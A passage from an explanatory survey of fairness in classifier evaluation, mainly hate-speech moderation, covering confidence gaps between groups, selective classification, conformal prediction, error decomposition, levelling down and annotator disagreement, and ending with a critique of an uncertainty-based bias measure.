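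This may have affected the published rankings. On the ambiguous WinoBias sentences, Mistral-7B ranked first on UCerF and was the most certain of the ten models, although the sensible response to most of these sentences is to be unsure. Wang and colleagues describe it as behaving equally whichever pronoun appeared, but the score shows only that it was about equally certain for both pronouns. To find out whether it followed stereotypes, we would need to check which occupation it chose.

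## When does a difference in confidence matter, and when does it only reflect a harder task?

A classifier's confidence affects people when a system acts on it. For example, a platform might automate decisions on posts classified with at least 80% confidence and send the rest to human moderators. Suppose it receives 1,000 posts about each of two groups, and confidence falls below 80% for 50 posts about group A and 400 about group B. If 98% of the automatic decisions are correct for each group, an audit of those decisions would find equal accuracy, even though eight times as many posts about group B go to moderators.

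Whether this harms group B depends on what happens to posts in the review queue. If review takes two days and the platform hides posts until then, the average delay is 0.1 days for posts about group A and 0.8 days for posts about group B. If queued posts stay up without being reviewed and a quarter of them are hateful, 100 hateful posts about group B stay online, compared with 12 or 13 about group A. But if the moderators are quick and always right, group B is better off, because the classifier makes 19 mistakes in the 950 posts it decides about group A and only 12 in the 600 it decides about group B. An evaluation therefore needs to report how many of each group's cases go to review, how long they wait and how accurate the final decisions are.

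### When leaving out unsure cases widens a gap

In selective classification, or abstention, a classifier gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested whether every group benefits.

They used five datasets in which models tend to learn a misleading pattern. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, blond hair is much more common among women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men. A model trained to recognise blond hair may rely on signs of gender and fail on those men. In Civil Comments, comments that mention Christianity are usually non-toxic, so models often miss the toxic ones. The researchers made a separate group for each combination of label and attribute,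 such as toxic comments that mention Christianity. Accuracy for that group is therefore the model's recall on those comments.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer cases, but the worst group's accuracy did not always rise. On CelebA, it started below 50% and fell further. On three datasets, including Civil Comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of all cases. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

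Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale where 0 means a probability of 50% and 1 means a probability of about 88%. A threshold τ removes all the answers with margins between −τ and τ, which leaves:

accuracy = share with margin ≥ τ / (share with margin ≥ τ + share with margin ≤ −τ)

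Here are three invented groups whose margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 | Share of cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong, so the threshold removes 74% of the right answers but only 62% of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, accuracy rises with the threshold if the model is right at least half the time to begin with, and otherwise falls.

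Even a group that gains accuracy may gain less than it should. The researchers compared each model with a hypothetical one that withholds the same number of right and wrong answers but chooses them without regard to group. If the first two groups in the table were equally large, the hypothetical model would give the second group an accuracy of 77% instead of 68%. The real models did clearly worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst group.

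Training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which reduces the loss on whichever group the model handles worst, made the groups more equal before any abstention. The worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as the model answered fewer cases. Accuracy still dropped for two MultiNLI groups when the model answered very few cases. The researchers checked the 20 most confident predictions in these groups and found that 17 of the examples were mislabelled, so much of the apparent drop came from errors in the test data. Group DRO needs group labels for the training data, which developers often lack.

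These datasets contain strong misleading patterns, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what usually happens. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) tested abstention on five common tabular datasets, including COMPAS, and found that it did not reliably widen or narrow differences between groups. On an income task based on US census data, the most accurate method answered 83% of cases and reduced the error rate from 22% to 18%. The gap between groups in the share of positive predictions rose from 18 to 19 points. The equalized odds gap fell from 0.17 to 0.15, but random abstention also reduced it to 0.15.

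Rosenblatt and Witter point out that this seems to contradict Cooper and colleagues, who had found abstention promising for fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter's comparison even gave abstention an advantage, because they chose how often each method abstained partly to keep the gaps small. A developer who adds a confidence threshold can expect fewer errors in the remaining answers, but has to measure the effect on each group separately.

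### How conformal prediction works

Instead of withholding an answer, a model can give several. Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. For a rate of 90%, it works like this:

1. The developer sets aside a calibration set, for instance 99 labelled texts that the model has not trained on.
2. Each of these texts gets a non-conformity score, which measures how badly the correct label fits the model's prediction. A simple choice is one minus the probability the model gave to that label. If the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.05.
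3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. In general, with n texts and a tolerated error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new text, the model calculates a score for every possible label and puts each label with a score no higher than the cut-off into the prediction set.

If the cut-off is 0.70, a label needs a probability of at least 0.30 to enter the set. A text with a 0.95 probability of being hateful gets only the label "hateful". A text with a 0.60 probability gets both "hateful" and "harmless", which shows the user that the model is uncertain.

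The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If the new text comes from the same source as the 99 calibration texts, its correct label's score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even for a bad model, although its sets will be larger.

Coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, and the 90% guarantee applies only to average coverage over all cases. With 800 texts about group A and 200 about group B, coverage could be 94% for group A and 74% for group B. The sets would then contain the right answer for 752 + 148 = 900 of the 1,000 texts, which meets the guarantee.

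### Equal coverage can help groups unequally

*With Malice Towards None* (2019) proposed equalized coverage, which means giving every group the same coverage. The paper mainly discusses numerical predictions, where the model gives a range instead of a set. A wide range gives little information about a person, but it at least shows the model's uncertainty. If the ranges are wider for one group, the paper recommends collecting more data.

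Developers can equalize the coverage of prediction sets by calibrating separately for each group, which gives each group its own cut-off. This requires enough calibration texts about every group. With fewer than nine texts about a group, the formula for 90% coverage gives a position past the end of the list of scores, so the set has to include every label.

Coverage can be equal across groups but still vary within a group. If a quarter of the texts about group B are hateful, the group's overall coverage could be 90%, with 98% for harmless texts and only 66% for hateful ones. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) therefore proposes equalizing coverage between people in different groups who have the same true label. Its theory and experiments indicate that this standard is generally incompatible with equal coverage across groups, so a developer usually has to choose between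 the two.

A different objection concerns what people do with prediction sets. For *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people online for three tasks. Participants guessed people's occupations from photos they saw for one second, guessed occupations from short biographies, or recognised emotions in recordings of actors. The researchers grouped the people shown, described or recorded, not the participants.

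Each person answered 50 questions. Some had no help, and others saw prediction sets that aimed for 90% coverage. The table compares sets based on one shared cut-off with sets based on a separate cut-off for each group. The coverage and size columns give the largest difference between groups. To get the last column, the researchers calculated how much the sets improved the odds of a right answer for each group, then divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A value of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

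| Task and groups | Cut-off | Coverage difference (points) | Set size difference (answers) | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, by age | Shared | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photos, by age | Separate | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | Shared | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies, by gender | Separate | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Recordings, by gender | Shared | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings, by gender | Separate | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

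On all three tasks, separate cut-offs made coverage more equal but the benefits less equal. This is probably because one group is harder for the model to classify, and the only way to raise that group's coverage is to add more answers to its sets, which makes them less useful. A set of six occupations, for example, helps less than a set of one. The easier group gets smaller, more helpful sets. With separate cut-offs, the odds of a right answer rose by 37% for photos of younger people, the group the model handled best, but fell by 9% for photos of older people.

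That 9% drop was not statistically significant, and Cresswell and colleagues report the benefit ratios without a significance test. The ratio can't be below 1, so chance alone pushes it upwards. If the two kinds of cut-off were equally good, separate cut-offs would still have the higher ratio on all three tasks one time in eight. The agreement across tasks makes the result plausible but doesn't prove it.

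The researchers recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead. In their data, differences in set size were strongly correlated with unequal benefits, but this correlation comes from only nine combinations of task and method, and one of them doesn't fit the pattern. A third method, which fixes the average set size, produced sets of almost equal size for biographies of men and women (a difference of 0.01), yet its benefit ratio was 1.34, the highest for that task.

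Equalized coverage is still useful for stating accurately how often a prediction set will be wrong for each group. It doesn't ensure that people who use the sets will make equally good decisions about each group, and only a test with those people can show whether they do.

### Why a model may find one group harder

Lower confidence about a group can have an innocent explanation. The texts may be more ambiguous, the labels may be less consistent, or the model may have seen too few examples.

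Base rates alone can produce a large difference in confidence. Suppose a model can learn nothing useful from the texts, so the best it can do is predict each group's base rate. If 5% of the texts about one group are hateful, the model will be 95% confident that each one is harmless. If 40% of the texts about another group are hateful, it will be only 60% confident. The Brier scores would be 0.0475 and 0.24, although the model can't distinguish hateful texts from harmless ones in either group.

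Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proposed a way to separate the causes of an error gap. Imagine training the same kind of model on many random training sets, and compare the results with the best prediction anyone could make from the available information. A group's error then has three parts:

- **Noise** is how often the true outcome differs from the best possible prediction.
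- **Bias** is how often the majority vote of the models differs from the best possible prediction. Here the word has its statistical meaning, not prejudice.
- **Variance** is how often an individual model differs from that majority vote.

With N, B and V for the average noise, bias and variance in each group:

error gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

For yes-or-no answers, the averages need weights, because a model that differs from the best prediction is sometimes right by luck. Suppose a text has a 90% chance of being hateful and 80% of the models call it hateful. Noise is 0.1, bias is 0 and variance is 0.2, which add up to 0.3. But the chance of an error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.26. The formula also gives 0.26 because it multiplies the noise by 0.6, the share of models that make the best prediction minus the share that don't.

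The remedy depends on which part of the error differs between groups. A gap in bias suggests that the model is too simple for one group, and a gap in variance suggests that it needs more examples. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs, no model can have equal expected errors unless it gets new information or predicts less well than the best possible model.

One study's main example used 32,561 census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 39% of the high-earning men and 45% of the high-earning women. It also wrongly predicted a high income for 11% of the lower-earning men and 3% of the lower-earning women. When the researchers increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates shrank by 40%. They estimate that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points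 in false positive rates, so more data would narrow the first gap but barely change the second.

Noise may explain some of the remaining gap. One method put the lowest achievable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, but another method's ranges for the two groups overlapped. Estimates of noise depend on their assumptions, so they can't establish that a gap is unavoidable.

Even real noise can be unfair to a group, because it depends on what the developer chose to record. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available information explains managers' pay better for men, and that more detailed job categories might reduce the gap. A moderation model that receives only the text of a comment has the same problem.

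A difference in confidence can also depend on the type of model. *DispaRisk* (Vasquez, Domeniconi and Rangwala, 2024) gives the example of a lender whose decisions about urban applicants depend mostly on credit scores, while those about rural applicants depend on combinations of several factors. A simple model would be less confident about rural applicants even if the data contained all the relevant information. A more powerful model might not be, so a group that seems harder to predict can be harder only for the model being used.

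Base rates and the amount of data don't always explain a gap. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from their clinical notes. Death rates were similar for Hispanic patients (10.3%) and Black patients (10.9%), but the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of all five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%. In another test, on book reviews, rating predictions were worse for books by women, but the researchers' estimates suggest that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could remove that gap completely.

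### When unequal results are fair and equal results are not

A gap between groups can remain even in the best possible model, one that always gives the true probability based on the available information. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) considered several ways in which groups can differ and found that, in each case, such a model does not necessarily perform equally well for every group.

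In the example with 1,000 posts about each group, suppose the best possible model is right about 98% of clear posts and 60% of ambiguous ones, whichever group they describe. If 50 of the posts about group A and 400 of those about group B are ambiguous, the model sends exactly those posts to review. If it had to classify every post, its accuracy would be 96.1% for group A and 82.8% for group B. The model treats similar posts alike, so this gap comes entirely from the larger share of ambiguous posts about group B.

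Pfohl and colleagues recommend controlled comparisons to check for this. The evaluator reweights the cases in the whole population so that their mix matches one group's, then compares the results. In the example, accuracy on a population with 40% ambiguous posts would be 82.8%, the same as for group B, so the mix of posts explains the whole gap.

A controlled comparison can also miss a flaw in the model. For example, the "ambiguous" posts may contain dialect that any speaker of it would understand, and a better-trained model would be right about 95% of them. The comparison would still find no difference, because the model misclassifies posts in that dialect equally often whichever group they are about. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish poor training from a harder task.

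Evaluators can also compare the model's calibration in each group. A harder task does not explain a difference in calibration, because a model that made the best possible predictions would be well calibrated for both groups. But a poor model can also pass this test, for example by predicting the group's base rate for every text.

Experiments with these comparisons used US census data, with people grouped by race and ethnicity. When the task was to predict who had public health insurance, differences in people's recorded characteristics mostly failed to explain the gaps between each group and the whole population. Adding race and ethnicity to the model's inputs improved the predictions for nearly every group. When the task was to predict income, recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity helped less. Gaps for the same groups can therefore have different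 causes in different tasks.

Equal performance does not prove fairness either. If the best possible model would be 94% accurate for group A and 98% for group B, a model that is 94% accurate for both is less accurate for group B than it could be. The test data can also leave out the cases that matter, for instance if a platform tests only on posts that users reported.

All of this assumes that fairness requires the most accurate prediction for each group. Pfohl and colleagues say developers shouldn't take this for granted, because even an accurate model can cause harm, depending on how people use it.

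### Closing a gap by making results worse

A developer can also close a gap by making the model worse for the better-off group, which researchers call levelling down. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) examines this problem in image classifiers and divides their errors into the same three parts that Chen and colleagues use.

*Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, Shui and Arbel, 2023) gives an example, comparing patients aged 60 or over with younger ones on three models that sort photos of skin lesions into eight types. The first model trained on all the data. For the second, the researchers discarded images until both age groups had the same number of each type, which left 8,332 of 18,850 images according to the paper's detailed counts. The third used group DRO. Balanced accuracy here is the average recall over the eight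 types.

| Training method | Accuracy, 60 or over | Accuracy, under 60 | Balanced accuracy, 60 or over | Balanced accuracy, under 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 78.7% | 76.8% | 72.6% | 66.8% |
| Equal numbers | 77.3% | 76.7% | 63.7% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 79.6% | 78.4% | 72.0% | 71.3% |

With equal numbers of patients from each age group, the gap in accuracy fell from 1.9 to 0.6 points, but accuracy fell for both groups. The gap in balanced accuracy fell from 5.9 to 3.2 points because older patients lost almost 9 points, while younger patients gained 0.1. Judged by the gap alone, this would look like an improvement. Group DRO reduced the gap even more, mostly by improving results for younger patients, so narrowing a gap does not have to depend mainly on worse results for one group.

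Mehta and colleagues then checked whether the models' uncertainty was useful for both age groups. They removed the least certain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose for both groups with the model trained on all the data, and the gap between them shrank. Accuracy also rose with the model trained on equal numbers from each group, but the gap grew. The second model looked fairer when all predictions were counted, but less fair when uncertain cases were excluded, as a hospital might want to do.

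The evidence for a general trade-off is mixed. Group DRO made predictions of the severity of Alzheimer's symptoms more accurate, and the gap shrank further when the researchers removed uncertain cases. The skin lesion results are imprecise. The original accuracy gap of 1.9 points is about one and a half times its standard error, and the test set had 24 images per age group for some lesion types. Discarding more than half of the training images could also have damaged the uncertainty estimates. A developer who uses any of these methods should check each group's results with and without the uncertain cases.

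### Confident errors in the hate speech audit

Confidence can also fail to reveal a gap between groups. In the HateCheck audit, two models missed far more hateful statements about women than otherwise identical statements about other groups. Wang and Song asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 1. When the models made mistakes, their average confidence did not differ systematically between target groups, so the missed statements about women did not stand out as unusually uncertain.

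Sending low-confidence answers to human review would reduce such a gap but not remove it. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women, and an average of about 5 when the same statements were about other groups. If moderators caught half of the misses in every group, 16 would remain for women and an average of 2 or 3 for the other groups. The gap would fall from 8.3 percentage points to about 4, but there would still be more than six times as many misses for women as for the average other group.

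Some models' confidence was also a poor guide to their errors overall. The AUC for separating right from wrong answers by confidence was 0.925 for GLM, 0.904 for DeepSeek and only 0.778 for MiniMax. MiniMax stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors, so reviewing only answers below 0.9 would miss most of them.

MiniMax also treated the groups most alike, which shows that unreliable confidence and unequal errors are separate problems. Wang and Song don't give the average confidence for each group. A language model's self-reported confidence may also differ from its internal probabilities, which the audit did not test. Those probabilities might have revealed more about the statements on women.

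## Whose judgement counts as the correct answer?

Error rates depend on whose labels an evaluator treats as correct. HateCheck's creators chose the labels for its sentences, but in many other datasets several annotators label each text. Annotators often disagree, and if annotators from one social group regularly disagree with the rest, the final label can leave out their view.

### About a group, by a group or labelled by a group

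Comparing the groups that texts describe, the groups that wrote them and the groups that labelled them can reveal different harms.

Hy4's extra misses on statements about women are an example of a gap between the groups that texts describe. Such a gap can mean that a model protects some groups less than others or, if the errors are false alarms, that it removes more harmless discussion of those groups.

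Classifiers can make more errors on some groups' posts than on others'. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies in which classifiers wrongly flagged posts as toxic when they were written in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans. Comparing error rates across groups of authors can show that people lose harmless posts because of how they write, even when the topic is an everyday one.

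A model may reproduce some annotators' judgements more closely than others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 language models with human annotators who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. Most of the models matched White annotators more closely than Black or Asian annotators. If a platform used such a model, one group's sense of what is offensive would have more influence on the rules for everyone. Datasets such as SBIC and CREHate allow this kind of comparison because they record details about their annotators.

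A good result on one comparison is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Suppose Muslim and non-Muslim annotators all recognise a coded insult against Muslims, but a model does not. The model disagrees equally with both groups but leaves Muslims less protected.

### What a majority label removes

For example, ten people might each label the same 100 texts. Seven of the people belong to group A and three to group B. Members of each group agree among themselves, but the two groups disagree on 60 of the texts.

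| Number of texts | Group A (7 people) | Group B (3 people) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| 25 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| 20 | Hateful | Harmless | Hateful |
| 40 | Harmless | Hateful | Harmless |

A model that reproduces every majority label has an F1 of 1 against those labels, although its output differs from group B's labels on all 60 disputed texts. Against group B's labels, it has 15 true positives, 20 false positives and 40 false negatives, so its F1 is 30/90, or 0.33. A model that reproduced every group B label would have an F1 of 0.33 against the majority labels, and a developer would probably reject it.

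Group B's view is lost before anyone computes a score. If the dataset contains only majority labels, breaking the score down by the group described or by author will not reveal that view, because the first model makes no errors in any subset.

Hiring more annotators per text can make this worse. If a dataset's creators draw three people at random for each text from a large pool with the same 70:30 mix, group B has the majority on about 22% of texts. With eleven people per text, it has the majority on about 8%. Extra annotators reduce the effect of careless answers, but they make it rarer for the smaller group's view to become the label.

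*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured how well majority labels represent individual annotators in eight tasks, by comparing each person's labels with the majority labels on the same texts. In the joy recognition task, the majority labels agreed with most annotators about equally well. In the sentiment task, they agreed very little with about a third of annotators, more than 450 people. Some of these people may have misunderstood the task or answered carelessly, so low agreement does not always mean that the dataset lost a point of view.

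Dataset creators often try to remove careless annotators before taking a vote on the labels. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) studies this practice in sexism detection and warns that it can under-represent valid minority opinions, and that models trained on the resulting labels can amplify the bias. The usual quality checks encourage the practice, because creators can raise a dataset's agreement score by removing the people who disagree (*The Consensus Trap*, a 2026 review).

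As an alternative, *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposes training a model to predict each annotator's label separately. This keeps more of the minority's views, but the researchers warn that a developer could undo the benefit by giving less weight to annotators who often disagree with the majority.

Language models that replace human annotators raise the same problem. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether such a replacement is justified. The test draws three human labels for each text, swaps one for the model's label and measures how well the three labels agree before and after. By default, the model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed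 when the larger group dominated the pool.

Omar and colleagues designed the test to check for the view that annotators share, so this result is intended. They suggest running the test separately for each group when different perspectives matter. That requires at least three labels per text from every group, and the ten annotators in the example would only just provide enough.

### How much does an annotator's background explain?

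The ten-person example assumes that group membership determines a person's labels. Real annotators are much less predictable.

In one of two US studies by Sap and colleagues, 641 people rated the same 15 posts: five that were anti-Black, five in African American English and five that contained swearing. They also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard set that measures racist beliefs. The more strongly people held those beliefs, the less offensive they found the anti-Black posts (the correlation was −0.51). Black annotators rated these posts as only slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 compared with 3.59 out of 5), which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. Racist beliefs therefore accounted for about 26% of the variation in these ratings, and race for about 1%.

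Part of the first correlation is unsurprising, because the belief questions cover denial of racial inequality and some of the posts express much the same idea, so people were partly rating their own opinions. The other study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts.

The researchers found no significant difference between white and Black annotators in how offensive they rated posts in African American English, though they had expected white annotators to give higher ratings. In the larger set of posts, conservative annotators did rate posts in African American English as more offensive. A dataset creator who recruited annotators by race alone could therefore miss differences related to politics.

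These findings also complicate the case for preserving minority views among annotators. The outvoted annotators may belong to the group under attack, but they may also be people who see nothing wrong with anti-Black posts. Keeping each annotator's label shows both kinds of disagreement, but a platform still has to decide whose judgement its rules should follow.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to predict people's labels from their backgrounds. They combined five datasets, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, and trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict the label a particular annotator would give. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's background (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

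When the test used new texts but annotators who were in the training data, the background details improved the predictions. The identification number improved them much more, and adding background details to it made no substantial difference. When the test used annotators who were not in the training data, background details gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

To explain the difference, Orlikowski and colleagues looked at which annotators had benefited. The gains came mainly from people whose combination of demographic details was unique in the test set. If only one annotator is a Black woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The details gave no consistent benefit for people with common combinations, so the model had learned how certain individuals answer but very little about how groups do.

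Groups may still differ. Suppose 40% of one group and 50% of another, equally large group find a comment offensive. Guessing "not offensive" for everyone is right 55% of the time, and knowing a person's group cannot improve on that. The model may also have had too few people to learn from, since three of the five datasets had between 261 and 506 annotators. The background details did not include politics or beliefs, which mattered most in the study by Sap and colleagues. Orlikowski and colleagues also mention an earlier study that found the opposite: background details improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

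### Do models disagree more with some groups of annotators?

Two studies from 2026 seem to differ on whose judgement counts as correct. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) used the language model gpt-oss-120b to label texts from three datasets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech. It sampled 1,000 human labels from each dataset and counted an error whenever the model's label differed from the individual annotator's.

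None of the differences in error between groups was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The paper counts 21 tests and its table lists 24, but the conclusion is the same for either number. The largest gap the researchers highlight was in the sarcasm data, when the prompt included ten labelled examples. The error rate was 0.38 for ratings by Black evaluators and between 0.23 and 0.30 for ratings by the other ethnic groups.

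The figure of 0.38 comes from 117 ratings, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.47. A test across all four ethnic groups gave a p-value of 0.161, so if the true error rates were equal, gaps this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The gap may be real, but this sample is not enough to establish it.

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a given group would object to a text. One of their datasets contains 350 conversations with chatbots, each rated for safety by more than 100 people. gpt-oss-120b generally made larger errors about rarer and narrower groups. All 16 models tested did worse as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women.

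| | Mehrotra and colleagues | Amin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model gives | A yes-or-no label | The percentage of a group that would object |
| What counts as correct | One person's label | The group's average label |
| Groups compared | Broad, such as women or Asian people | Broad and narrow, with up to three attributes combined |
| Result | No significant difference in error | Larger errors for most narrower and rarer groups |

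Both results can be true because they measure different errors. Suppose 30% of a broad group and 30% of a narrow group find a text hateful, but a model estimates 30% for the broad group and 45% for the narrow one. Its estimate is right for the broad group and 15 points too high for the narrow one. If it has to give a yes-or-no label, it labels the text harmless for both groups and contradicts 30% of the people in each, so the labels don't show that its estimate was worse for the narrow group.

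Mehrotra and colleagues' results on other data fit this explanation. When they used GPT-5.2 to estimate each age group's average judgement of offensive comments, its estimate was off by 14 percentage points for annotators aged 18 to 34 and by 28 points for those aged 50 or over.

A model can also have the same error rate on two groups' labels while making opposite mistakes. In the hate speech data, three Muslim immigrants and three other people in the UK labelled tweets about Brexit. One group marked 21% of the sampled tweets as hateful and the other only 5%, but the model's error rate was between 0.15 and 0.17 for both when its prompt included examples. Suppose one group calls 21 of 100 tweets hateful, and the other calls only 5 of those 21 hateful. A model that flags those 5 and 8 more of the 21 makes eight errors by either group's labels, but all eight are misses for the first group and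 false alarms for the second. The paper does not report the two kinds of error separately, so we can't tell whether the real errors followed this pattern.

The results for narrow groups also have a weakness, because Amin and colleagues treat the average of a group's ratings as the correct answer, and an average of few ratings is unreliable. Suppose 40% of a population would object to a conversation and a model correctly predicts 40%. The observed percentage would typically be about 7 points from the truth with 50 raters and about 22 points with 5. The model would seem to do worse on the group with 5 raters even though its answer was correct.

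The researchers found that GPT-5.1's larger errors came from consistently estimating too high or too low. One unusually strict rater in a small group could still have caused this pattern, because nearly all the raters judged every conversation, so that person would have shifted the group's average each time.

Narrower groups were not always harder to predict. Several models did better on young men with no more than a high school education than on young people in general, perhaps because the models' training data contained more about those men.

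To settle the question, researchers would need to test one model on the same texts and groups, measure both kinds of error, and recruit enough people from each group to estimate how much of the error comes from having few raters.

### When a group average misrepresents its members

Even an accurate average can hide disagreement within a group. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. When the ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, both groups average 0.375, although the women disagreed much more than the men.

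For this reason, the researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five answers with the full spread of a group's ratings. The gap between White and Black annotators was modest. For models trained to follow instructions, it equalled moving about a fifth of the probability by one point on the scale. The gap shrank with equal numbers of annotators from each group, but these models still matched White annotators best.

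Developers sometimes try to correct such a gap by telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group. In these tests, telling the instruction-trained models to answer as a Black person moved their ratings further from those of Black annotators on average, and the effect was strongest for offensiveness. Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the overall average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

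The human averages can also be misleading. In a sample of 1,000 ratings of Reddit comments, Mehrotra and colleagues found that men gave higher offensiveness ratings than women, averaging 1.77 out of 5 compared with 1.58. Occhipinti and colleagues found a difference of only about 0.01 points in 12,489 ratings from the same source. The larger gap in the smaller sample was probably due to which people and comments it happened to include.

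Mehrotra and colleagues warn against assuming that any one member of a group shares the group's average view. In their data, two annotators aged 18 to 24 gave the comment "Still not as scary as autism" the highest rating for offensiveness, while most of those aged 45 or over gave it the lowest. But one annotator in their fifties also gave it the highest rating, and a label based on the average for older people would not have reflected that person's view.

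## What did the study of eleven hate speech models find, and does its measure hold up?

In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested eleven hate speech models by combining each model's uncertainty with the social groups of annotators. They concluded that F1 hides a bias against non-white annotators, which a measure of uncertainty can reveal. Their main measure depends heavily on how often annotators disagree and not at all on how sure the model is, so their evidence for a hidden bias is much weaker than the conclusion suggests.

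### The models and the annotators

Eight of the models were smaller language models trained to recognise hate speech or abuse. Urbinati and colleagues included every such model that was downloaded from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, at least 1,000 times in November 2024. The other three, Mistral-7B, Olmo-7B and Bloom-7B, are general language models that classified the posts without seeing any labelled examples. All eleven are far weaker than current systems.

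The study needed datasets that record each annotator's label, gender and ethnicity, and it used two. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced SBIC, a collection of posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. SBIC's annotators lived in the United States and Canada, and 82% were white. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced CREHate, which contains 980 posts from SBIC and 600 new ones from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five people from each of those four countries and five from the United States labelled every post.

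| | SBIC | CREHate |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 44,671 | 1,580 |
| Individual labels | 146,254 | 42,546 |
| Average labels per post | 3.2 | 26.9 |
| Labels that differ from the majority label | 4.9% | 9.7% |

Urbinati and colleagues sorted the annotators into white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. They left out non-binary annotators, of whom there were very few, and anyone who had labelled fewer than 20 texts. In CREHate, the 20-text minimum probably removed many British annotators, because 405 of them produced 7,900 labels between them, an average of 19.5 each.

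The groups here are therefore the people who labelled the posts, not the people the posts describe.

### From the Brier score to two measures of bias

The study uses the Brier score as its non-conformity score. The researchers calculate it twice for each label, once as if the annotator's label were correct and once as if the majority label were. The difference is the conformity delta:

delta = Brier score against the annotator's label − Brier score against the majority label

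Suppose the majority calls a post harmless, one annotator calls it hateful, and the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.6. The Brier score is 0.16 against the annotator's label and 0.36 against the majority's, so the delta is −0.20. A negative delta means the model's prediction is closer to the annotator's label than to the majority's.

For the first measure, Uncertainty Divergence, the researchers count how many deltas are negative, zero and positive. They do this for all annotators together and for each group. They then compare the two sets of shares with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If P is the share of all labels in a category and Q is the group's share, then:

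Uncertainty Divergence = Σ P × ln(P / Q), added up over the three categories

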